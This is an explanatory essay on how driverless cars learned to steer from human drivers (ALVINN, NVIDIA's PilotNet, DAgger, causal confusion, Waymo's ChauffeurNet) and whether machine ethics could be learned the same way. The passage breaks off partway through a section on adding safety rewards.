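# Learning to drive from human drivers, and whether cars can learn ethics the same way

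## What it means for a car to learn from human drivers

A driverless car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a person. Much of this software learns from examples people supply. Engineers record a person driving, and a program adjusts itself until it responds to a view of the road roughly as that person did. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a vehicle following roads this way by the 1990s, and engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA did the same with a modern neural network in 2016.

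A car can learn to keep its lane by copying a person, which raises the question of whether it can learn whom to protect the same way. The question is most acute in an unavoidable-harm case, where every action open to the car will, as far as anyone can tell, injure someone. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a well-known example in which a child runs into the road just before a one-lane tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the side of the tunnel and kill its passenger. Milder versions come up on ordinary trips, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how early to slow down outside a school. People disagree about whether these are ethical choices at all.

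The dispute belongs to machine ethics, a field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, an early statement of the field's aims, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked how to get a machine to act as if it were a moral agent, and put off the question of whether it could genuinely be one. How to get the machine to act that way is the useful question for cars too, since a pedestrian's safety depends on what the car does, whether or not it has an inner life.

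### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how, for more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of modules, each passing its result to the next. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, the sensing module collects raw camera images, radar echoes and laser distance readings. Perception identifies the cyclist, a lane edge and a parked van in that data, and estimates where each is and how fast it is moving. Prediction forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path, perhaps waiting and then passing wide. Control operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow that path.

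End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one trained model that turns sensor data into a driving action or path, with no hand-written steps in between. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end even if it has recognisable parts, such as an internal map of the scene, as long as training shapes those parts to serve the final plan.

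A car's design determines where engineers could put an ethical rule. In a modular car with a hand-written planner, an engineer can open the planning code, find the minimum distance from a cyclist and change it. An end-to-end model has no such line to edit, because the distance it leaves results from its training examples. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the difficulty of tracing a bad decision to its cause among the main weaknesses of the end-to-end approach. Engineers can still add a written rule to an end-to-end car as a safety check between the model's output and the wheels.

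### Copying, trial and error, and inferring goals

A demonstration is a recording of what a human driver saw and did, used as a training example. It might be ten seconds of camera footage from a bend, with the angle of the steering wheel at each instant. A policy is the function a system learns from demonstrations. It takes what the car senses as input and outputs a driving action or a planned path. For example, given an image of a left-hand bend, it might output "turn the wheel four degrees left".

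Imitation learning means training a policy to act as human drivers did in demonstrations. For example, a car might learn from many recorded motorway merges to time its own merges as those drivers did.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form. It treats driving as a prediction problem: given the situation, predict the human's action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the standard formulation. The data are pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the action the driver took in it. The policy, written π_θ, contains a large set of adjustable numbers θ. Training looks for the θ that minimises

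average of L(π_θ(s), a) over all recorded pairs,

where L, the loss, measures how far the policy's action lies from the driver's. Suppose the driver turned the wheel four degrees left and the policy proposes one degree. If L is the squared difference, the loss for that instant is nine, and training nudges θ in whichever direction shrinks it. Repeat this over hours of driving and the policy comes to steer much as the driver did.

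Two features of the method matter for ethics. First, its formula measures only the difference between the car's action and the driver's. It doesn't include pedestrians, rules or reasons, so training treats a swerve around a pothole the same way as a swerve around a dog. Second, the method assumes that the expert driver acts optimally, so even a careless action counts as correct by definition.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns without a human driver, by trial and error against a score called the reward. Training usually takes place in simulation, where crashes do no damage. A simulated car might gain a point for each metre of progress towards its destination and lose a thousand for a collision. After enough attempts, it learns to brake behind a stopped lorry. The reward still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide how many metres of progress should offset a near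 miss. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers of end-to-end systems now commonly use behavioural cloning first to get a competent driver, then reinforcement learning to deal with rare and dangerous situations.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers the goals, or the reward, that would explain it. If recorded drivers regularly slow down beside parked cars, the method might infer a reward that penalises passing a blind spot at speed, and a policy trained on that reward would also slow down beside a hedge. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) traces the idea's use in driving to Abbeel and Ng, who in 2004 looked for a reward under which the expert's driving scores higher than everyone else's. They used this method to reproduce different driving styles on a simulated highway.

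Inferring drivers' goals from their behaviour could help a car learn ethics that carry over to roads those drivers never drove, but the recordings may not show which goals the drivers had. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the problem is ill-posed, because several different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. A driver who always leaves cyclists plenty of room might be concerned for the cyclist, worried about the paintwork or afraid of a fine, and any of these motives would explain the recorded path. They would predict different behaviour only where protecting the cyclist requires some sacrifice from the driver, and the recordings may contain no such situation.

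### Top-down and bottom-up ethics

The vocabulary of machine ethics comes largely from Wendell Wallach, a bioethics scholar at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher then at Indiana University. With the psychologist Iva Smit, they wrote *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper on strategies for making software act morally. Its subtitle included the terms top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, which Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* later brought to a wider audience. The paper was about artificial agents in general, and the three writers' best-known driving example, from a year later, was a driverless train.

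In the top-down approach, people write principles or rules into the system. A programmer might give a car the principle that it should minimise the number of people hurt, and the car would rank its possible paths by that standard. Allen, Wallach and Smit note that a rule can be as specific as "Obey posted speed limits" or as abstract as "Never cause harm to a human being", and that designers must also decide whether it is absolute or can give way to other goals. They acknowledge that philosophers' principles often lead to incompatible recommendations, or to none, and that a machine required to weigh all the consequences of an act would never finish calculating.

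In the bottom-up approach, the system learns right conduct from examples rather than being given principles. Allen, Wallach and Smit suggested the moral development of children as a possible model, but added that this process is not especially reliable at producing moral adults. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a hybrid system as one that starts with some rules or values and then modifies them.

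The meaning of "bottom-up" has narrowed, and this causes trouble. For Wallach (2007), it covered methods inspired by evolution, developmental psychology and theories of learning, and even fine-tuning by an engineer. Etzioni and Etzioni define it as learning through "observation of human behavior in actual situations", without formal rules or a moral philosophy. Later writers adopted this definition, including Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), who cite it in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*.

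But a machine can learn ethics from examples without watching anyone behave. Charisi and colleagues describe a program by Anderson and Anderson that learned from a collection of ethical dilemmas. Each dilemma paired two actions, with one marked as more ethical, and used whole numbers to describe each action's features, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. The program extracted a general rule for preferring one action to another from these cases. This is bottom-up learning under the older definition but not under the newer one. An argument against learning ethics from drivers therefore does not necessarily count against learning it from other kinds of examples.

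### Three kinds of human data

The phrase "learning from people" covers at least three sorts of material, and the debate often runs them together.

One thing a car can learn from is what drivers do. Car makers collect demonstrations of this in bulk from vehicles on the road, including the moments when a human supervisor takes over from the software. A system can learn from them what a driver would probably do in a given situation. The demonstrations include speeding and tailgating as well as courtesy, and they seldom come with the driver's reasons.

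Cars also learn from how people label images. An annotator draws a box around a shape in a photograph from a car's camera and marks it "pedestrian." A perception module trained on enough of these labels can find pedestrians in new pictures. The annotator has answered a factual question and given no opinion on how much risk a car may impose on pedestrians. A car must detect pedestrians to spare them, and missing one can be catastrophic, but skill at detecting them is weak evidence about whether a machine can learn to spare them.

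A car could also learn from what people say should be done. Researchers ask people to choose between options and record their answers. Preference learning fits a model to these stated choices, which a car could then use. Ethicists and psychologists have gathered many such answers through surveys about crashes, but stated preferences also have a more everyday use. Guan and colleagues list the preferences of human raters, along with recorded human driving, among the signals that researchers use to train driving models.

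These sources can conflict, even when they come from the same person. A man who drives at 40 in a 30 zone outside a school every morning may sincerely say in a survey that cars should keep to the limit near schools. A car would learn to speed there from his driving, but to keep to the limit from his answer.

The distinction also reveals a gap in the argument of the paper that set out the dispute. Etzioni and Etzioni's precedents for bottom-up learning are two vehicles that learned from human driving and improvements in pedestrian detection, which normally relies on labelled images. They then warn that a car that learns by watching drivers will learn what is common instead of what is right. In support, they cite a 2016 experiment in which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people for their opinions. Most respondents wanted driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number of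 pedestrians, as long as they were not involved themselves, but for their own use they wanted a car that put its passengers first. This finding is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn ethics from surveys, but it is little evidence of how the same people drive.

### The dispute in outline

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni framed the question in a way that has shaped much of the argument since. They accepted that the bottom-up approach had worked for what they called "non-ethical aspects" of driving, which usually means skills that look purely technical, such as keeping in lane. But they denied that this success sets a precedent for ethics. They argued that learning to respond to a red light is different from coming to appreciate why one must take special care around a cyclist.

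Researchers hold three positions on whether a car can learn ethics the way it learns to drive. Some think that people's choices, collected in a suitable form, can teach a car ethical conduct much as demonstrations teach it to steer. Others think a car should take its ethics from law or from stated principles. Etzioni and Etzioni agree with this second group only about relying on law. They called programming a moral philosophy into a car "highly implausible", and for choices that the law leaves open they proposed an "ethics bot", a program that would infer the owner's moral preferences from that person's past actions and instruct the car to follow them. A third group argues that no driving task is free of ethics, because choosing a speed or a gap already distributes risk among people. On this view, a car that has learned to drive from humans has also learned some ethics from them, good or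 bad.

They disagree on three questions. The first is whether human driving is a standard worth copying. The second is whether a driver's actions in the half-second before a crash show the driver's values or only reflex speed. The third is whether the differing choices of millions of people yield one set of values that a car could act on.

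## How cars learned to steer and to see pedestrians

Etzioni and Etzioni cite three engineering precedents, each in about a sentence: the road-following van at Carnegie Mellon University, software for spotting pedestrians, and NVIDIA's car. Whether any is a good precedent for learning ethics depends on what the engineers used as examples and what they counted as success.

### ALVINN's simulated roads

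Dean Pomerleau built the van's driving program, ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies the signals that reach it by their weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The van, a modified Chevrolet called the Navlab, carried a video camera, a laser range finder and its own computers.

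The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1989, used a camera image of only 30 by 32 points. Each point gave the brightness of one patch of the scene in blue light, where road and verge contrast most. The network also received an 8 by 32 grid of distances from the range finder and one input indicating whether the road in the previous image had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which in turn fed 46 outputs.

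Forty-five of the outputs stood for steering directions, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right, and the last tracked the brightness of the road. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a "hill" of activity across the steering units, with 1.00 at the correct direction, 0.89 on either side of it, then 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10, and zero everywhere else. His later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, explains why. Two nearly identical views of a road call for nearly identical steering. A hill can shift slightly to match, but if only one unit were switched on, the network would have to jump from that unit to the next.

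Pomerleau trained this version without anyone driving the van, using a program that drew 1,200 artificial road scenes with varied positions, lighting and noise. He thought it would be hard to photograph enough real roads in enough conditions, and moving the camera would have meant starting again. Because the program set the road's position in each scene, it could also supply the right answer, the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. He trained the network with backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the desired output and works backwards through the layers, changing each weight a little to reduce the difference.

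After 40 passes through the 1,200 scenes, ALVINN came within two units of the correct direction on about 90% of new simulated images. It then steered the real van along a 400-metre path through campus woods, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. Colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had driven the same course at twice that speed, using hand-written image processing on a faster computer. But tuning their programs had taken many months, while training ALVINN took half an hour.

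The simulated roads soon became a limitation. When they curved less than the real one, the network handled sharp bends poorly. At a fork, it could respond to both branches, making the steering swing between them. Simulating multi-lane and off-road driving would have needed a far more elaborate program.

### Learning from a person at the wheel

Pomerleau's solution was to train the network on a person's driving. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the method, which he called training "on-the-fly" and which amounts to live behavioural cloning. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the latest camera image and steering direction. Pomerleau also made the network much smaller, keeping the 960 image points but using only five hidden units and 30 steering outputs. He had found that the video image alone was enough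 for following a road.

Examples of good driving turned out not to be enough to train a network. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network the view from a metre too far right, or how to steer back. When the network drives by itself, small errors will take it there, and those errors can grow from one moment to the next.

Pomerleau therefore used software to create the missing training examples. For every camera image, it made 14 altered copies in which the van appeared to be in a different place. In one version of the method, it shifted the view by up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotated it by up to six degrees. In another, it made seven shifts each way in steps of a quarter of a metre. For each copy, it then calculated the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. For example, if the driver was going straight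 down a straight road, the correct direction for a copy in which the van seemed to be half a metre too far right was a gentle left turn.

No driver ever made that turn. ALVINN learned how to recover from a mistake through geometry and Pomerleau's assumption that a van that has strayed should return to the driver's line. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it came from Pomerleau rather than from the recordings.

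Repetition caused another problem, because after a long straight stretch the network would lose what it had learned about bends and steer straight ahead. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 training examples. Each new image and its 14 copies replaced 15 old ones. In the version with fixed shifts, he removed ten that the network already handled well and five at random. He needed the random removals because drivers sometimes steered wrongly for a moment. The network could not fit those examples, so they would have piled up if he had removed only the easy ones. Random removal deals with brief mistakes, but it would not correct a bad habit that runs through all of the driving.

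After about 50 rounds of this, or roughly five minutes of driving, the network could follow the road it had trained on, including stretches it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt access road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult intersection.

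Nobody programmed the networks to look for particular features. On multi-lane roads, they developed detectors for painted lines, and on single-lane roads, for the edges of the road. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. It drove well in one direction, but when Pomerleau sent it back the other way, with the ditch now on the left, it swerved from side to side. Following the ditch had matched good driving while the network was learning to copy the driver's steering, so the training data could not distinguish between the two.

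Pomerleau also combined a network that followed roads with one that avoided obstacles. He wrote a rule that gave the road-following network control unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn, in which case avoiding the collision came first. This was already a hybrid in the terms of machine ethics, because the networks learned their driving skills from examples while Pomerleau set the priority between them by hand.

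### The 1996 comparison and the four-lane claim

Etzioni and Etzioni take their account of ALVINN from a 1996 technical report on training time by Batavia, Pomerleau and Thorpe, *Applying Advanced Learning Algorithms to ALVINN*. A driver still had to drive for about two minutes before the network could take over, which the researchers blamed partly on backpropagation. They compared three alternatives with backpropagation. Quickprop speeds up learning by estimating the curve of the error and taking larger steps towards its lowest point. Cascade Correlation starts with no hidden units and adds them one at a time during training, and Cascade 2 is a related method. The researchers also analysed the hidden units to see what the network was learning. They do not say in their abstract which method worked best.

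The two-minute figure supports Etzioni and Etzioni's statement that training took two to three minutes. They also wrote that ALVINN could drive on four-lane roads after training only on one-lane and two-lane roads. Batavia and colleagues do not mention this in their abstract, and Pomerleau's earlier papers give some reason for caution. The generalisation he described there was to new stretches of the same road and to different weather. He had found it more efficient to train separate networks for one-lane and two-lane driving than one network for everything, and the two kinds of network relied on different features of the image.

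The claim could still be true. A network that steers by the painted line beside its lane might cope with a four-lane road, because the view just ahead looks much the same however many lanes there are. But that would show only that a learned skill carries over to scenes that look alike. A car would need more than this to handle an ethical choice that the drivers it learned from had never faced, because two scenes can look alike but differ in the one way that matters, such as whether the shape at the kerb is a bin or a toddler.

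### Learning to detect pedestrians

Etzioni and Etzioni base their account of pedestrian detection on two news reports in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Mark Harris reported in 2015 that a pedestrian detector from Google might make driverless cars cheaper. Jeremy Hsu reported in 2016 that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was making cars better at spotting pedestrians.

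During training, such a detector examines many regions of each labelled photograph and gives each one a score p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the region contains a pedestrian. A common loss is −log(p) when the annotators marked a pedestrian there and −log(1 − p) when they did not. If the region contains a pedestrian, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so training changes the weights most where the network assigned a high probability to the wrong answer. Engineers can also collect the detector's false alarms, such as lamp posts and postboxes, and add them to the training data as examples of things that are not people.

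Researchers score the detector on labelled photographs it has not seen. A predicted box counts as a match if it overlaps an annotator's box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common requirement is at least 0.5. If both boxes are 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the prediction is 10 pixels too far to one side, they share 4,000 of the 6,000 pixels they cover, which gives 0.67 and counts as a match. If the prediction is 20 pixels off, they share 3,000 of 7,000, which gives 0.43. This is scored as both a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector has roughly located the person.

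Engineers summarise a detector's results with its miss rate and its number of false alarms per photograph. If a detector finds 880 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set of 2,000 photographs and raises 200 false alarms, its miss rate is 12%, with 0.1 false alarms per photograph. Engineers can lower the miss rate by accepting boxes with lower scores, but false alarms then go up, and a car that brakes for every false alarm is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous to follow. The labels cannot determine how low a score to accept. An average miss rate also doesn't show whether the detector misses some kinds of pedestrian more often than others.

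A pedestrian detector learns from labelled images, not from anyone's driving, so it is a weaker precedent for learning by observation than the 2017 article suggests. It is a better precedent for training a model on manoeuvres that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. This could in principle be done in much the same way, since a detector learns to reproduce annotators' judgements about which shapes are pedestrians when it is given new images. However, annotators rarely disagree about whether a shape is a person, and there is much less reason to expect them to agree about manoeuvres.

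### NVIDIA's car

The third precedent is the closest to what people usually mean by learning from drivers. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described DAVE-2, a car that steered using only camera images. It was named after DAVE, a small radio-controlled car that had learned to drive off-road from a person's steering more than ten years earlier. DAVE had crashed about every 20 metres in difficult terrain.

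The team mounted three cameras behind the windscreen of the data-collection car and recorded the driver's steering along with the video. They stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car was making. A bend with a radius of 50 metres is stored as 0.02. On a straight road r is infinite, which a computer cannot use, but 1/r is zero. Left turns have negative values and right turns positive ones.

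The finished car steers using only the central camera. The other two helped with the problem Pomerleau had encountered, since the left camera sees roughly what the central camera would see if the car had drifted left. The team simulated further shifts and rotations by warping the images, and gave each altered image a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. This required treating the ground as flat, which distorted poles, trees and other cars in the images and caused trouble later.

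They used a convolutional network, which is suited to images. It slides small filters, here three or five pixels square, across the picture, and each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 weights to learn. One layer standardised the image, five were convolutional, and three turned the features these had found into a single number, the proposed value of 1/r. Training minimised the average squared difference between the proposed 1/r and the desired one, which was the driver's own command or, for an altered image, the corrected command.

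By late March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of driving, most of it from New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow, by day and by night. They asked drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as usual. They wanted the network to learn lane-following, so they discarded every part in which the driver was changing lanes or turning. They also included extra images of bends so that the network would not be biased towards going straight.

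Before road tests, the team ran the network in a simulator that replayed recorded video and adjusted each image to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, and calculated

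autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100.

In their example, ten interventions in 600 seconds take up 60 seconds, or a tenth of the time, so the car is 90% autonomous.

On the road, they measured the share of time the car steered itself. It was about 98% on a typical drive from their office to a nearby town, and the car also covered ten miles of a busy divided highway without any intervention. Since each intervention was counted as six seconds, 98% means that a person took over about every five minutes. The figure leaves out lane changes and turns from one road to another, and it counts every intervention the same, whether the car was drifting towards an empty verge or a cyclist.

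The network found useful features by itself. When the team looked at its internal activity for a picture of an unpaved road, the outline of the road stood out clearly, although no one had labelled road edges for the network. For a picture of a forest, the activity was mostly noise.

NVIDIA's network had learned to steer within a lane and very little else. It could not choose a route or start a turn, so a person had to take over at intersections. It did not control speed either. In the first road tests, the car's existing adaptive cruise control did that, keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Etzioni and Etzioni's statement that the car "was able to drive on its own" therefore overstates what it could do. Most decisions about how much risk to impose on other people involve speed or when to pull out, and the network made neither kind of decision.

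### From DAVE-2 to PilotNet

NVIDIA kept developing the system under the name PilotNet. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes five years of this work. Early versions steered for about 10 kilometres on a highway between necessary interventions. By mid-2020 the best version averaged about 500 kilometres. On one trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 kilometres with heavy rain and night driving, the driver had to intervene once on the highway.

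These figures cover stretches of highway where the car only has to follow the road, not places where highways split or merge. The system used one camera and had no laser, radar or map. In a summary of the project, *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System*, NVIDIA warned that the 500-kilometre result is therefore not directly comparable with most other published ones. The company proposed PilotNet as one layer of a larger system rather than a complete driver.

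PilotNet also began producing a path for the car to follow, instead of a steering angle as in the 2016 car. It produced seven paths at once, including ones for staying in lane, moving left or right, and taking an exit, and a separate navigation system selected one.

The engineers later changed what they trained the network to copy. At first, it copied the path the human driver had taken. In 2019 they noticed that new versions were scoring increasingly well in simulation but driving less steadily on real roads. Some networks that had learned only to stay in lane were making perfect lane changes in the simulator wherever the human in the original video had changed lanes. The shortcut of treating the ground as flat had left small distortions in every shifted image, and these revealed where the human driver had been. The networks had learned to follow the distortions, which the team called cheating.

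To measure how much the driver's position in the lane affected a network's, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver keeping close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A network that steers by the road should stay in the middle in both simulations. A network scored 0% if the driver's position had no effect on it and 100% if it moved over as far as the driver did. If the driver was a metre off centre each time and the network followed by half a metre, it scored 50%. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. When the team instead trained networks on the centre line of the lane, as marked by human labellers, the scores fell below 5%. These networks also drove very well on the road.

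The most successful version of PilotNet, the best-known precedent for copying drivers, no longer copied the driver's path. The engineers still used video from human driving, but people looking at the images decided where the car should have been. This new target also required more accurate lane-keeping than human drivers managed. NVIDIA scored lane-keeping by subtracting a car's typical distance from the lane centre, in metres, from one. Human drivers scored about 66%, or typically 34 centimetres off centre, while PilotNet in simulation scored about 80%, or 20 centimetres.

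The team also used a method from *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) to find which parts of an image determined PilotNet's path. On a street without markings, PilotNet used the lower parts of parked cars. At a busy intersection, it used the lines painted in the direction of travel and not those of the pedestrian crossing. This is correct for keeping in lane, because the stripes of a crossing don't show where the lane goes. A driver who cared about the people on the crossing would look at them first, but PilotNet's training target did not require that.

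### Why these tasks suited learning

Examples were plentiful in all three cases. Every second of ordinary driving produces images paired with the driver's steering, Pomerleau turned each of his images into 15, and annotators can label more photographs as long as there is money to pay them. Unavoidable-harm cases are much rarer. Etzioni and Etzioni cite US figures for 2013 of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, or about one every 1.3 million miles. NVIDIA's test routes covered about 100 miles in three hours, and at that pace its 72 hours of driving would cover about 2,400 miles. The team would have needed more than 500 times as much driving to expect one injury, and most injuries involve no choice about whom to hurt.

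Feedback was quick too. The network's output can be compared with the right answer immediately, and a bad network makes visible mistakes within minutes on the road. When NVIDIA prepared a demonstration for a Las Vegas trade show in January 2017, the team tuned the car in rainy weather. It drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes once the fencing and banners around the track changed. The engineers collected new data on the spot and retrained the network, and the car drove well for the rest of the event. They could correct the problem quickly because anyone watching could see that the car had left its lane, whereas a car that passes cyclists too closely might do so for months before it hit one.

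The engineers also agreed on what counted as success. They could all identify the middle of a lane and tell whether a box drawn around a pedestrian fit. Because of this agreement, Pomerleau could teach his network to recover from errors his driver never made, and NVIDIA could replace the driver's path with a better one. Drivers pass cyclists often enough to supply plenty of examples, but no line on the road marks how much room is enough. An engineer who suspected that drivers were leaving too little room would have to find the right distance somewhere other than in the recordings.

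## Where copying human drivers fell short and what was added

Pomerleau and the NVIDIA team both had to create artificial examples of a car returning to its lane, because their drivers seldom left it. Later work showed that without such examples, a policy can match a human driver almost perfectly on recordings and still drive badly, so most leading developers no longer rely on imitation alone.

### How small errors grow

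Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out the problem mathematically in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and a policy trained by behavioural cloning disagrees with the human driver with probability e in the situations the driver encounters. If the task were labelling photographs, the policy would make about eT mistakes, because a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. But a driving policy's mistakes change its later inputs. If it steers a little wide, the car reaches a position the driver was never in, and the error rate e, which holds only for situations the driver encountered, no longer applies.

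In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most e. A mistake at the first step costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. If the expert's own cost is zero, the expected cost is therefore at most

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

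which grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell had earlier stated the result in a slightly looser form, that the policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most eT². They also gave an example in which the cost really does grow this fast, so no cleverer proof could remove the square.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong has e = 0.0001, and for one minute of driving T is 600. Then eT is 0.06 and eT² is 36. The policy has about a 6% chance of making any mistake during that minute. If the mistake spoils a single step, the expected number of spoiled steps is 0.06. If it spoils the rest of the minute, which is 300 steps on average, the expected number is about 18, or half the eT² bound.

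To avoid this growth, Ross and colleagues had the expert correct the learner in the situations it reached by itself. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with ordinary behavioural cloning. The learner then drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation. The researchers add these answers to the demonstrations, retrain the policy on everything, and repeat. Once the policy has a low error rate e in the situations it reaches, its total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the total penalty grows only in proportion to T.

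Behavioural cloning and DAgger were compared in a racing game on a track floating in space, where a kart that steered badly fell off. With behavioural cloning, recording more laps by a human player did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes. A driver can correct a half-metre drift in a second or two, but no later driving can undo an injury to a cyclist. When one mistake can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The theory therefore gives more assurance about tasks like lane-keeping than about collisions.

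DAgger is also hard to use on real roads, because the learner has to make mistakes before anyone can correct it. The shifted camera images that Pomerleau and NVIDIA used were an easier substitute.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also fail through causal confusion, which means it has learned to respond to something that accompanies the driver's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the dashboard, a policy can predict braking very well from the light. When the policy drives by itself, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A policy that cannot see the dashboard has to find a better cue, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

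More recordings of the same kind would not expose the fault, since the light and the braking go together in those too. An open-loop test compares the policy's output with what a recorded driver did, while in a closed-loop test the policy's own actions determine its next inputs. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused policies have low error in open-loop tests but perform poorly in closed-loop ones.

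The car's own recent motion can mislead a policy, just as the brake light can. Drivers who are braking now were usually braking a fraction of a second ago, so a policy that sees the recent past can usually match them by repeating the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

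De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies learned to drive, identical except that one also had a record of the car's past path. That policy was better at predicting what drivers did in recordings it had not seen, but it drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other policy, and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a great deal, but it also needed more than twice as many interventions.

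De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. If someone could switch the brake light on without touching the brake, the driver's reaction would show that the light does not cause braking. In practice, they train a network that can ignore any chosen combination of inputs. They then find out which combination to ignore, either by letting different versions of the network drive or by asking an expert about situations where the versions disagree. Both methods need information beyond the original recordings.

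Causal confusion matters for ethics because a policy can also learn considerate driving from the wrong cues. When a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing, the car in front often slows down. A policy might learn to respond to that car's brake lights rather than to the pedestrian. It would look courteous in traffic but fail to stop when it reached the crossing first.

### ChauffeurNet

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a project at Google, faced both problems even with far more data than earlier researchers had. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. Waymo's perception software drew the scene from above, so the network didn't have to interpret camera images. The drawing covered a square 80 metres across and showed other road users as boxes, along with the lanes, traffic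 lights, speed limits and intended route. From this picture the network produced a path for the next two seconds, and separate software operated the steering and brakes.

A network trained only to imitate human drivers would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have gone round. The team also saw a risk in giving the network the car's recent positions. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only when those positions showed the car already slowing down, and then never stop when it drove by itself. So in half the training examples the team hid the past positions and left only the current one, which forced the network to rely on other cues, such as the stop sign itself.

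To teach recovery, they moved the car in some recorded paths by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. They also added penalties to the network's training. One measured how much the car's predicted position overlapped with the boxes around other road users, and another measured how much of it lay off the road. The recordings contained no real collisions for the first penalty to act on, so they let some of the altered paths run into other vehicles. In a random half of the examples, they switched off the reward for matching the human, leaving only the penalties and related training signals.

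Bansal and colleagues tested five versions in closed-loop simulation, adding these ingredients one at a time. They ran 20 variations of each situation. When a parked car blocked part of the road, the final version hit it in 10% of cases, while the other four collided about half the time. When the car started out of position on the approach to a bend, the final version always recovered and the version that only imitated never did. The final version was not better behind a slow car, where it twice tried too aggressively to get past and grazed the edge of the road.

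On 10,000 recorded examples, the first version, which only imitated, came closer to the human driver's path than the last version did, although it drove far worse in simulation. Judging the two by how closely they copied people would therefore have favored the worse driver.

The final version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs. But the team said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software, and suggested that rare situations and merging would require reinforcement learning in simulation.

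### Adding a reward for safety

Four years later, researchers at Waymo and Google tried this in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022). They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A model estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss in each segment. The researchers ranked the segments by that estimate so that they could test policies separately on the hardest ones.

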